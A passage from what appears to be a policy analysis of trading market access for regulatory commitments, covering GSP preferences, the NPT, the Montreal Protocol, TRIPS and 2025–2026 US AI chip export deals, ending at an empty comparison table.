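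Suppose a country exports €1 billion of clothing a year to the EU, and the duty is 10% without preferences, 8% under GSP and zero under GSP+. If export volume stays the same, losing GSP costs €20 million a year in extra duty, while gaining GSP+ saves €80 million, so the reward is the stronger incentive in this example. But granting GSP+ also gives the EU a new threat, because it can later withdraw GSP+ and return the country to the 8% GSP rate, which would cost €80 million a year.

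The two schemes are difficult to compare by counting successes. When a threat works, the country changes its conduct and the EU withdraws nothing, so a list of withdrawals consists mostly of failed threats. GSP+ has the opposite problem, because a country must ratify a list of conventions to qualify. Every member looks like a success on the day it joins, even if it would have ratified anyway or later ignores the conventions.

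The same biases would affect statistics on chip licences. An exporter that never revoked a licence might have deterred every breach or missed those that occurred. If it granted licences only to countries that had already passed a testing law, all of its customers would have such a law even if the licences had no effect. A researcher would need to know what each country was doing before it heard about the licence offer.

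Preferences can also end for reasons unrelated to the conditions. As Conconi notes, the EU removed Hong Kong, South Korea and Singapore from its scheme in 1998 because they had made enough economic progress. A country removed in this way no longer risks losing tariff cuts if it weakens its labour laws, so those laws last only if they have support at home.

### What the text of an agreement makes enforceable

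Researchers can also read trade agreements and record which promises are legally enforceable. Horn, Mavroidis and Sapir did this in 2010 to compare EU and US agreements, as Conconi reports. They called a provision "WTO-plus" if it went further on a subject the WTO already covered, such as tariffs or intellectual property, and "WTO-extra" if the subject was outside the WTO's mandate, such as labour or environmental standards. An AI safety clause would presumably be WTO-extra.

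Horn and his colleagues call the many unenforceable obligations in the EU agreements "legal inflation". Counting clauses would therefore exaggerate how much the EU obtained from its partners. Counting references to "trustworthy AI" in recent trade agreements could lead to the same mistake.

Hofmann and colleagues extended this method to 52 policy areas in 279 agreements among 189 countries. According to Conconi, more than half of the agreements have legally enforceable rules in some WTO-plus areas, and more than a third have legally enforceable WTO-extra provisions. States can therefore make binding commitments on subjects outside the WTO. But the second figure combines many subjects, so it does not mean a third of agreements contain enforceable environmental rules.

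A rule with enforceable wording may still go unenforced. A treaty might let the exporting country bring a case when the importing country fails to test its models, but the exporter's government may never do so if its chip companies want to keep their customers. A duty to publish accident reports could change developers' behaviour even without a tribunal, if customers read the reports and buy from someone else.

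Treating all agreements alike can also hide the effect of the demanding ones. Conconi cites a study of 587 trade agreements by Dür and colleagues, who found that the agreements increased trade on average, largely because of the deep ones. A future study of AI clauses would need to separate a promise to "cooperate on AI safety" from an obligation to test every large model before release.

### Why compliance rates can mislead

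States often accept obligations that they already meet. Suppose 100 countries are offered easier chip licences in return for requiring safety tests, and 40 already require them. Of these 40, 36 sign, along with 4 of the other 60. A year later, 2 of those 4 have introduced tests, and no other country has changed its rules.

The agreement then has a compliance rate of 95%, because 38 of its 40 members require tests. Only 4 of the 60 countries outside it do, or about 7%. Simply comparing the two rates suggests an effect of 88 percentage points, although the agreement changed the rules in at most two countries.

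Comparing each country with its own past would remove most of this error, because it would show that the share of members with tests rose only from 90% to 95%. But the two countries that added tests might have been about to do so anyway, and signed because the agreement required nothing more of them. The same doubt applies to human rights and environmental clauses, since a government that accepts a strict clause may already be planning reforms.

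Selection can also make linkage look less effective than it is. An exporter might demand safety clauses only from the countries with the worst safety records. Those countries would then have more accidents than countries without the clauses, even if the clauses had prevented many. Politics within the state making the demand also affects whether an agreement includes such clauses. Lee cites a 2020 study by Postnikov and Bastiaens, which found that environmental and labour groups are more successful at getting social clauses into trade agreements under majoritarian electoral systems than under proportional representation.

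Failed talks make these problems worse because they often leave no public record. Konken (2021) used archives to trace every preferential trade negotiation that the United States or Canada began between 1980 and 2020. The two countries signed and ratified 35 agreements, but another 31 attempts, almost half the total, produced no treaty and would be missing from a database of signed agreements.

If demands for strict standards caused some talks to fail, the standards in signed agreements are the ones that partners found easiest to accept. For example, an exporter could propose demanding tests to ten importers and sign only with the three that already ran such tests. The published record would show three agreements with perfect compliance and omit the seven refusals. Governments could help future researchers by recording what they offered and demanded in AI talks that collapsed, though they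 may prefer to keep this secret while they are still bargaining with others.

### Secret breaches and changing tests

The evidence on signing applies to AI better than the evidence on compliance. Governments offered trade to obtain alliances for much the same reason that an exporter might offer chips to obtain a testing law, and both sides can see whether the other has signed. Breaches of an alliance are usually visible, since an ally that stays at home during an invasion cannot hide it, but an AI developer can skip a test or conceal the result without any outsider noticing.

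Secrecy affects the statistics as well as the enforcement. Suppose developers in one country skip the required tests for 20 models a year. Inspectors detect one in ten of these breaches, so they record 2. A chip deal then brings in better inspectors, who detect half of all breaches, and developers now skip the tests for only 10 models a year. The inspectors record 5 breaches. Someone using these figures would conclude that the deal had more than doubled violations, when it had halved them. Researchers could reduce this error by estimating how many breaches the inspectors miss, for example by retesting a random sample of models.

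The speed of AI development also makes safety obligations hard to specify. The agreement with Peru could refer to existing environmental treaties, but a clause that named a particular safety test in March might be out of date by November because new models had abilities the test did not cover. The parties could let a technical body update the tests, but the importer would then be accepting obligations it had not seen and might ask for more chips in return. A general duty to test "adequately" would make it harder for a tribunal to establish a breach. Annual data on whether each country required tests would also not distinguish countries that had kept their tests current from those still using last year's.

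## Three historical package deals: nuclear technology, ozone and patents

The histories of three large bargains show some of what a negotiator would want to know but statistics on many agreements leave out, such as who insisted on linking the issues and what each side expected to happen if it refused. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most states promised not to acquire nuclear weapons in return for civilian nuclear technology. Under the Montreal Protocol, states stopped making chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, partly to avoid trade restrictions and partly in return for money. In the Uruguay Round, developing countries accepted strict patent rules together with better access to rich countries' markets.

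### Nuclear technology: restraint in return for access

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) entered into force in 1970 and has 191 parties. It defines nuclear-weapon states as those that had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967, namely the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China. Under UNODA's *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, every other party promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept safeguards, which are inspections and accounting by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, Article IV recognises a right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits all parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Article VI commits them to negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament.

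These promises differ in precision. A state without nuclear weapons must bring a safeguards agreement into force within eighteen months of starting to negotiate it. The promise of access has no quantity, price or named supplier, and the promise of disarmament has no date.

The treaty also bars its parties from supplying nuclear material or specialised equipment to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards apply to the material. At first a state could stay out of the treaty and still buy, as long as it allowed inspections of what it bought. In 1992 the main suppliers began requiring inspections of all the buyer's nuclear activities. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and all three built weapons, so losing access did not deter the states that most wanted a bomb.

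A party can leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty with three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a weapon in 2006. Suppliers can stop deliveries to a state that leaves, but they cannot take back what its engineers have learned.

### Strict terms for one buyer and exceptions for another

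The treaty leaves the details of each sale to the governments involved. American law requires an agreement under Section 123 of the Atomic Energy Act before US companies can export reactors or fuel. The United States has negotiated such agreements with 50 countries, according to the National Law Review's *United States Opens a New Chapter in Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (2026). Two of these agreements, both with Gulf states, have very different terms.

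In 2009 the United Arab Emirates (UAE) permanently gave up enriching uranium and reprocessing spent fuel, as the Cato Institute's *Three Problems with the US-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026) recounts. Both processes can produce fuel for reactors or explosive material for nuclear bombs. This commitment became known as the "gold standard".

Saudi Arabia signed a 30-year agreement in July 2026 without them. The agreement could allow enrichment on Saudi soil, initially below 5% and possibly up to 20% after further review. It also leaves out the Additional Protocol, which gives the IAEA wider powers to look for undeclared activities. Most other recent American nuclear deals include that protocol, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump's Saudi Civilian Nuclear Deal Faces A Key Senate Vote* (2026).

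The two governments instead signed a separate safeguards agreement, which the Trump administration considers an adequate substitute. The Arms Control Association (2026), in *The U.S.-Saudi Agreement for Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, objects that the agreement appears to cover only the limited number of sites where the two countries work together. Outsiders cannot fully settle the matter because two side letters on carrying out the deal remain secret.

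In return, American companies get priority access to the Saudi nuclear programme, according to an administration memo described in NPR's *Trump administration signs commercial nuclear deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026). According to the memo, the United States also has no obligation to transfer enrichment technology. It therefore kept some control over the most dangerous equipment, but it gained a commercial advantage without the safety terms it had obtained from the UAE.

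The buyer's alternatives may explain part of the difference. Khaleej Times' *US says it reaches nuclear power deal with Saudi Arabia* (2026) reports that Saudi Arabia had long said it could turn to China or Russia, which have different proliferation standards. But the UAE had alternatives too, and bought its reactors from South Korea. The UAE may have cared less about enrichment, or Washington may have cared more in 2009 about preventing it, and two cases are not enough to tell these explanations apart.

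The Saudi deal also shows how a linkage can disappear during negotiations. President Biden's administration had offered nuclear cooperation and a security guarantee in a package in which Saudi Arabia would establish relations with Israel. President Trump has insisted that his deal also depends on this, but the signed text omits the requirement, according to The Times of Israel's *Trump’s Saudi civilian nuclear deal faces US Senate vote amid Republican concerns*. If a condition is only in one side's speeches, the other side can ignore it without breaching the agreement. As of early December 2026, the deal was due to take effect after 14 December unless both houses of Congress voted to stop it.

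An exception for one buyer can weaken the terms for others. The UAE agreement lets the Emirates ask for new terms if another Middle Eastern state gets better ones. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear proliferation expert at Harvard, told NPR that Iran would be less likely to accept intrusive inspections if Saudi Arabia did not have to. A chip exporter that waived safety tests for one importer could expect every importer that had accepted the tests to ask for the same waiver.

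### The complaint about access and disarmament

Many states without nuclear weapons say that they have kept their side of the treaty and received too little in return. Suppliers often refuse to sell enrichment technology even to parties that accept inspections. In 2008, however, the suppliers exempted India from their rule that a buyer must open all its nuclear activities to inspection, although India had never joined the treaty and had tested weapons. The exemption gave India much of the benefit promised to states that joined.

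Suppliers can reply that Article IV covers only peaceful uses that conform with the ban on acquiring weapons, and that it does not oblige anyone to make a particular sale. This is a fair reading of the text, but it means the buyers had secured little in writing, and it does not explain the exemption for India.

The complaint about disarmament is harder to answer. Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026) reports that the nine nuclear-armed states had 12,241 warheads in January 2025. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals, expired in February 2026. The Arms Control Association's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* argues that none of the NPT's five nuclear-armed members can credibly claim to be complying with Article VI.

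A conference to review the treaty ended without agreement in May 2026, the third in a row to do so. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) attributes this to both the war in Iran and the five powers' resistance to serious disarmament talks. The United States blamed Iran. According to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026), the final draft had already lost several stronger passages, including a call for a successor to New START and the principle that extending the treaty indefinitely does not mean possessing the weapons indefinitely.

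That principle refers to the 1995 decision to make the treaty permanent. The treaty originally ran for 25 years, after which a majority of the parties could choose how long to extend it. The states without nuclear weapons could have agreed to a short extension and made the next one depend on progress in disarmament. They lost that leverage when they agreed to a permanent extension. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, found the parties still divided in November over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses.

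Defenders of the nuclear powers sometimes reply that the NPT is not a disarmament treaty. A commentary in InDepthNews rejects this. It cites a 1996 International Court of Justice opinion that the negotiations must lead to disarmament, and the five powers' promise in 2000 to eliminate their arsenals. Another reply is that the world's warhead total has fallen by more than 80% from about 70,000 in the mid-1980s, though much of that drop came from the end of the Cold War.

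The best defence of the bargain is that a state without nuclear weapons also benefits when its neighbours do without them, however the nuclear powers behave. It might sign for that reason alone. The nuclear powers' broken promises would then make the bargain unfair but not worthless. States that controlled AI chips would face a similar complaint if they required tests abroad while their own developers trained larger models without such tests.

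### Ozone: trade restrictions, money and time

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were once commonly used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. They destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light from the sun. Two dozen governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987, and it took effect in January 1989. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, and by 2009 every member of the United Nations had joined. Rich countries had to end nearly all CFC production by 1996, and developing countries had until 2010.

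Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members within a year of the protocol taking effect. The original wording, reproduced in UNEP's *Article 4*, also barred developing-country members from exporting CFCs to non-members from 1993. The amended text from UNEP extended this export ban to all members. The amended text also covered products, so a country that stayed out could lose customers for its refrigerators.

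Despite the ban, members could trade with a non-member if they determined that it fully complied with the controls and had reported data to prove it. A government that objected to joining could therefore avoid the sanction by meeting these conditions. Members could also sell non-members equipment for recycling the chemicals or making alternatives.

In 1990 the members agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the agreed extra costs of switching to other chemicals. It started with $160 million for three years, plus up to $80 million if more developing countries joined, especially China and India. For 2024 to 2026, the members set its budget at $965 million.

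Many rich countries needed neither sanctions nor payments to accept the controls. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion and bring it benefits of well over $1 trillion, mainly by preventing skin cancer, even if no other country acted. The controls became cheaper for everyone because chemical companies soon developed substitutes and electronics firms found ways to clean circuit boards without CFCs.

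Payments seem to have mattered more for China and India. Both stayed out while the protocol offered them only longer deadlines and a threat of trade restrictions, and both joined soon after the members agreed on the fund in 1990. However, the import ban began the same year, so the dates do not prove whether the fund or the ban persuaded them. Both countries also had large home markets, which made a trade ban less harmful to them than to a small exporter.

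Trade sanctions can reduce the payment needed to persuade a country to join a treaty. If converting its factories would cost a developing country 10 units and its own cuts would bring it a benefit of 2, it would join for a payment of 8. If staying out also meant losing trade worth 5, it would join for a payment of 3. The sanction saves the donors 5 units and leaves the country 5 units worse off than it was before the threat. The Multilateral Fund limits this effect, since its purpose is to cover the extra costs of conversion in full. Barrett's model of trade sanctions therefore captures only part of how the protocol gained its members.

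Poorer countries have complained that conversion brought further obligations. Many of their factories replaced CFCs with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to the ozone layer, and later had to replace those too. The UNEP text shows the successive additions, including a ban from 2004 on trading HCFCs with states that had not accepted the controls on them.

Compliance checks rely partly on data that governments report and on import and export licences, both described in the WTO's *Vienna Convention and Montreal Protocol on protecting the ozone layer*. Atmospheric measurements provide a check that no government controls. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012, and a later study traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell, but the violation had continued for years before anyone published evidence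 of it.

### Patents: market access for stricter rules

Before the Uruguay Round ended in 1994, countries could largely decide for themselves what inventors could patent. India granted patents on methods of making a medicine but not on the medicine itself, so Indian firms could copy a foreign drug by making it another way. The Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS) required WTO members to offer patents of at least twenty years in all fields of technology, including medicines.

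In earlier trade rounds, a country could decline some of the agreements. Conconi notes that at the start of the Uruguay Round, governments adopted the "single undertaking", a rule that countries had to accept the agreements as a package. This tied TRIPS, the agreement on intellectual property, to lower trade barriers.

Developing countries wanted better access to rich countries' markets for their clothing and farm goods. Since the 1970s, rich countries had limited clothing imports from poorer ones with quotas. They promised to remove these quotas over ten years, but could leave 49% of the trade until the last day, 1 January 2005. In agriculture, they agreed to replace import quotas with tariffs and then cut tariffs by an average of 36% over six years. Many set the initial tariffs so high that the cuts made little difference.

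Developing countries were weighing TRIPS against an alternative that the United States and the European Community had made worse. *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (Steinberg 2002) explains that both joined the WTO and withdrew from the original GATT, so a country that stayed outside the WTO would have lost its legal claim to their earlier tariff cuts. The United States had also shown that it would punish weak patent laws without a treaty. In 1988 it imposed 100% tariffs on some Brazilian goods in a dispute over drug patents.

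Estimates of the result depend on what economists count. The World Bank's *Global Economic Prospects 2002* put American patent owners' gain from stricter rules at about $19 billion a year. *Reaping What You Sow* (McCalman, 2001) found that these transfers considerably reduced the round's benefits for developing countries and Canada.

Chaudhuri, Goldberg and Jia (2006) estimated that removing the Indian-made versions of one group of antibiotics from the market would cost India $305 million a year, mostly because patients would pay more or go without. Foreign companies would gain only about $20 million. Such studies leave out any new medicines that stronger patents might encourage, so they may overstate the total loss. But the benefit from new medicines would be small for diseases whose patients cannot afford patented drugs.

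The gains on the other side of the bargain were also uneven. The clothing quotas ended on schedule, but they had protected small exporters from stronger competitors. China joined the WTO only in 2001 and then took much of the new trade.

Compliance was easier to check than in the nuclear or ozone bargains, because patent laws and import quotas are public. The United States won a WTO case against India in 1997 because India had not set up a proper system for receiving patent applications on medicines. Developing countries could not bring a similar case over the slow removal of quotas, because the agreement allowed it.

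The dispute over medicines reached a crisis during the AIDS epidemic. In 2001 the Indian company Cipla offered a year's supply of HIV drugs for $350, when branded versions cost over $10,000 in rich countries. TRIPS already allowed governments to license a patented drug to another manufacturer without the patent owner's consent. But 39 drug companies had sued South Africa over a law intended to make medicines cheaper, and other governments feared similar lawsuits or American trade pressure.

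The companies dropped their case in April 2001, and that November the WTO's members declared that TRIPS should not prevent governments from protecting public health. Licences were still of little help to countries without drug factories, because a licence was meant mainly to supply the issuing country's own market. A 2003 decision let these countries import from a manufacturer abroad, but the procedure was so cumbersome that it had been used for only one order, of HIV drugs that a Canadian company supplied to Rwanda, by the time the decision became a permanent amendment in 2017. Developing countries thus obtained relief by reopening the bargain years after they had signed it.

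### Which features carry over to AI chips

The table compares four features of these bargains with a possible deal that exchanges chips for safety standards.

| Feature | Nuclear technology | Ozone | Patents | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers of the benefit | Several competing governments | Members' markets and the fund | A few large markets | Very few firms at many stages |
| Visibility of violations | Good at declared sites, poor at secret ones | Good, but with a delay of years | Good for laws | Good for large data centres, poor for skipped tests |
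| Substitutes | Rival suppliers | Other chemicals | Few comparable markets | Rival chips, rented chips and better algorithms |
| Speed of change | Decades | Years to decades | Years to decades | Months to years |

Chip suppliers look more concentrated than nuclear ones. In 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* counted between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide for each controlled nuclear good, but only one to three companies at many steps in the AI supply chain. This concentration favours plans for a chip agreement modelled on nuclear treaties. But the Saudi agreement suggests that the number of governments willing to sell matters as much as the number of firms. An importer might be able to resist safety tests if a second supplier had looser standards, even if that supplier's chips were somewhat worse.

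Nuclear safeguards are a reasonable guide to locating chips, because inspectors can count chips in a data centre much as they account for uranium, and a large centre is hard to hide. The safeguards are little help in checking whether developers tested an AI model properly. Air samples exposed the illegal CFCs, but training an untested model leaves no trace that scientists abroad can measure.

The ozone negotiators considered restricting products made with CFCs but not containing them, such as circuit boards. They concluded that this was not feasible because customs officers could not tell whether a manufacturer had cleaned a board with CFCs. Similarly, users of an AI service cannot tell from its answers whether the developer ran the required tests.

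Substitutes helped the ozone agreement because new chemicals replaced the harmful product and made compliance cheaper. They would weaken a chip deal, since countries that could get chips from new suppliers would find it easier to refuse the terms. The closest equivalent to a safe refrigerant would be a quick, inexpensive method of testing models, which exporters could share with importers as the Multilateral Fund shares the cost of new equipment.

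The speed of change in AI has mixed effects. A reactor can run for decades, while an importer that wants to train leading models must replace its chips every few years. As long as the importer still needs the exporter's chips, the exporter can check compliance before each new shipment. But a list of safety tests, unlike a patent law, could not remain adequate for twenty years.

Under the Montreal Protocol, a state that rejects controls on a newly added chemical counts as a non-member for that chemical only. The Global Atmosphere Division warned in a government note that members that had not ratified the 1990 additions or supplied data by 12 May 1993 would face a trade ban on the added substances. A chip agreement could adopt the same approach. An importer that rejected a new test would lose access to the newest chips but could keep buying older ones under the terms it had already accepted.

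## Conditions attached to American chips outside China

Between January 2025 and December 2026, the United States attached many conditions to sales of AI chips outside China. It asked buyers to guard the chips, to keep Chinese customers from using them and, in some cases, to invest in American data centres. The published terms of its main deals did not include testing AI models for dangerous abilities.

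### The AI Diffusion Rule

In the last days of the Biden administration, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports, issued the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), the rule sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost without restriction, while arms-embargoed countries such as China and Russia remained barred. Most countries fell into a middle group that could buy only a limited quantity, measured in equivalents of the Nvidia H100, a common data-centre chip.

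| Recipient in the middle group | Limit |
|---|---|
| One company, without a licence | About 1,700 H100s a year |
| A whole country, 2025 to 2027 | 50,000 H100s |
| A whole country whose government signed an agreement with the United States | 100,000 H100s |
| A major cloud company with trusted status | 7% of its AI computing power in any one country, and 25% of its AI chips in the whole group |

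The doubled quota was a standing offer of issue linkage, since a government could get 50,000 more chips by agreeing to American technology protections. However, the offer had value only for a country that would otherwise reach the cap, so a country planning to buy 20,000 chips had little reason to sign. Carnegie thought 50,000 chips would cover much of the commercial demand in most countries and named India as a likely exception.

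Data-centre companies could exceed the caps if they met strict security standards and reported on their operations. American companies also had to keep most of their advanced chips in the United States. In reviewing licence applications, BIS was to consider the destination, the amount of computing power and the security measures the recipient had accepted, according to Arnold & Porter's *Commerce Department Imposes Sweeping Global Restrictions On AI Technologies* (2025).

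The rule also covered model weights, the numbers a developer obtains by training a model, which a thief would need to copy it. If a model was trained on the largest clusters, companies could not store its weights in arms-embargoed countries and could export them only to firms based in close allies, under strict cybersecurity standards. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to destinations that accept "safety and security mitigations". Protecting weights is a narrow AI safety commitment, because it makes a dangerous model harder to steal but does not require anyone to find out whether the model is dangerous.

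Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. India and Israel complained that they were not in the favoured group, and chip companies objected to losing sales. Days before the deadline, the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule, so we don't know whether the quotas would have persuaded governments to protect chips or model weights.

Carnegie had recommended keeping the country groups and letting governments earn promotion to the favoured group, which would have been a much larger reward than a doubled quota. It warned against negotiating with each country separately. American officials had needed months to help arrange a deal between Microsoft and G42, an Emirati AI company, and never reached a wider agreement with the Emirati government. Carnegie expected dozens of such negotiations to produce either lopsided deals or a backlog that unintentionally stopped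 exports.

### The United Arab Emirates

The new administration chose to negotiate separate deals, beginning with the United Arab Emirates (UAE) in May 2025. The White House announced that the UAE would build or finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. The UAE also promised to bring its security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

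BIS wrote part of this bargain into its regulations in July 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), moved the UAE into a group of countries that BIS mostly reserves for close allies. Ata told Emirati readers in *Major US boost for UAE* that their country was the first Arab nation to get this status.

Even with the UAE's new status, chip buyers still need a licence unless the recipient and all the end users are on an approved list. According to Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* (2026), the list covers Emirati government agencies, G42, its affiliate Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle. It excludes companies that the Emirati state owns. Other firms can apply, and BIS will judge their ability to comply with its rules and their record of doing so. The National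 Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* (2026) describes the application process as "undefined".

G42 and Core42 have approval for only 270 days. By 6 April 2027 they must become American companies or apply to stay on the list. This condition is unusual because it concerns the firms' legal nationality rather than how they guard their chips or what models they train.

The package also extends well beyond AI, giving the UAE easier access to military items, commercial satellites and equipment for civil nuclear power. BIS cited the UAE's military partnership with the United States, its help during Operation Epic Fury and its own export controls as reasons for the change. Because the bargain covers so many matters, nobody can tell how much the UAE gave in return for the chips alone.

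### Dollar-for-dollar investment

BIS gave no ratio for the Emirati investment condition in the explanation it published with the July rule, although news reports often describe the condition as one dollar in the United States for each dollar spent on chips or data centres in the UAE. BIS mentioned more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the American economy as a whole and promised that chip sales would not compromise the construction of American digital infrastructure. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* (2026), by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that the approvals depended on the UAE's "reaffirmed commitment to make matching investments".

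Good evidence supports a condition of matching investment, but the evidence that the two governments measure the match in dollars is weaker. If a data centre costs $40 billion in Abu Dhabi and one of equal power costs $50 billion in Texas, a match by size, as in the White House announcement, would cost the investor $10 billion more than a match in dollars.

The investor owns what it builds, so neither sum is a fee. If an Emirati fund puts $10 billion into American data centres that earn 7% a year, when it could have earned 8% elsewhere, the condition costs it $100 million a year. If the fund would have made the investment anyway, the condition costs it nothing. An importer with money to invest may find this much easier than changing its laws. The exporter gets construction and jobs, but the investment does not make any AI model safer.

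### Saudi Arabia

Saudi Arabia has a smaller arrangement. In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, a more powerful chip than the H100, to Humain, an AI company owned by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. The department approved the same number for G42. Both companies had to meet security and reporting requirements, and the department promised to monitor them.

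That same week, the Saudi crown prince raised his promise of investment in the United States from $600 billion to almost $1 trillion. The timing suggests a connection, but it is weaker evidence of linkage than the explicit condition in the Emirati case. Saudi Arabia did not receive the promotion that the UAE did in July 2026, so its companies still need licences. Outsiders cannot check whether the security requirements cover model weights as well as chips, because the text has not been published.

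### The draft rule of March 2026

In early 2026 BIS drafted a rule that would have extended the Emirati formula worldwide. The Daily Perspective's *Trump Weaponises AI Chips as Global Bargaining Tool* (2026) describes its main thresholds, but an AI system wrote the article and its figures need confirmation from better sources. Orders of up to 1,000 GB300s would have received a simple review, and larger ones would have needed a licence and advance approval. If one company wanted more than 200,000 GB300s in a single country, that country's government would have had to make security commitments and invest in American AI infrastructure.

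Under the thresholds, a country with several medium-sized data centres would have faced only paperwork, while one that hoped to host a leading developer would have had to negotiate with Washington. The draft also applied to allies, so critics suspected it was meant to provide bargaining power more than to prevent smuggling. Saif Khan, a former security official in the Biden administration, thought it could help both to prevent diversion and to secure the largest supercomputers.

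A White House official distanced President Trump from the draft, which did not become a general rule. BIS continued to amend the older system. On 31 May 2026, for instance, it clarified a 2023 licence requirement that the withdrawal of the Diffusion Rule had left ambiguous (Wise, 2026, *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities*).

### The licence rule of November 2026

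BIS released the administration's main replacement for the Diffusion Rule on 16 November, after a scandal involving Nvidia. Press reports in late October had linked Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia, to a former executive of Megaspeed. This Singapore-based company runs data centres in Malaysia and had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Megaspeed denies diverting chips to China. Huang resigned on 12 November.

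Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia or Brazil, unless the recipient is based in the United States or has an American parent company. Exports to about 40 other countries already needed one, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026). BIS reviews each application individually, as it has done since January for Nvidia's H200 sales to China. Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power* reports that BIS will consider how well the importing country's export controls work and how closely the country cooperates on enforcement.

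The other part applies everywhere and requires a supplier to get a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that rents significant computing power to companies based in China or another arms-embargoed country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) reports that the threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s. Operators cannot avoid it by spreading the work over several connected sites. They must also check who owns their customers, and if they refuse to share the results, the exporter has to assume the worst.

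Until then, Chinese companies that could not buy the best chips could rent them in South-East Asia, so the controls moved Chinese demand to neighbouring countries. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the world's largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026).

These conditions target diversion, so a developer in Singapore with no Chinese customers or owners can satisfy them without testing its models. A Chinese hospital company that rents 1,000 H100s would trigger the licence requirement, even for a carefully tested diagnostic model. The rule exempts systems that only recommend products or content, so BIS can write conditions that depend on what a model does, but it has not required safety tests.

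Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that BIS deleted its control on model weights when it formally rescinded the Diffusion Rule. That control was the only earlier condition that dealt with models directly.

Under the rule, the Commerce Department will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them as punishment. This is enforcement linkage, since a country that ignored chip smuggling could lose sales of unrelated goods such as furniture or palm oil. The threat is more serious for a small exporter that depends on the American market than for Brazil, which sells much of its produce to China.

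### Pax Silica

Pax Silica is an American-led group of countries that cooperate on AI supply chains. It began in December 2025 with the United States, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel, among others, and had 26 signatories by November 2026. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* describes it as more transactional than earlier coalitions. Members contribute what the others need, such as Japanese and Korean manufacturing or Australian minerals, and at least three have promised money from their sovereign wealth funds.

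On 15 November 2026, ten members signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. It covers protecting "sensitive technologies" from theft and smuggling, and protecting "critical infrastructure" such as ports, energy and computer networks. The signatories also agreed to set up working groups, with five proposed subjects. The declaration does not offer any quantity of chips or require anyone to test models or report accidents.

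The declaration's vocabulary could mislead a reader looking for AI safety. The American government now writes "super intelligence" where others write "artificial intelligence", and according to a footnote, some signatories treat the two terms as equivalent. One proposed working group would cover "SI security and resilience" and might eventually discuss the security of models, but the declaration does not give it that task.

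The United States has also argued against safety restrictions within the group. In June 2026, when 35 countries signed a separate declaration on the opportunities of AI, Jacob Helberg, the American official in charge of Pax Silica, said that governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (The National, *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint*, 2026). The missing safety terms therefore do not show that importers would refuse to accept safety tests in exchange for chips, because the United States has not tried to negotiate that exchange.

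### Malaysia's promise on export controls

Some governments have agreed to follow American export controls in return for something other than chips. In October 2025 Malaysia signed an Agreement on Reciprocal Trade with the United States, in which it promised to align with American export controls on sensitive technology and to prevent its companies from undermining them. The United States kept its general tariff on Malaysian goods at 19% and exempted many products.

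Malaysia therefore made a promise about diversion, partly in return for tariff relief. That relief lost much of its value in February 2026, when the US Supreme Court ruled that the emergency law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. The promise did not protect Malaysia's access to chips either, since Malaysia was one of the five countries that BIS added in November.

BIS might reply that promising to align controls is different from enforcing them, and that Malaysian data centres were serving Chinese customers. Malaysia's trade minister seemed to recognise the concern. Shortly before the rule appeared, he announced that data centres would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

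### The terms compared

| Arrangement | American concession | Counter-concession | Type of condition | Enforcement | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
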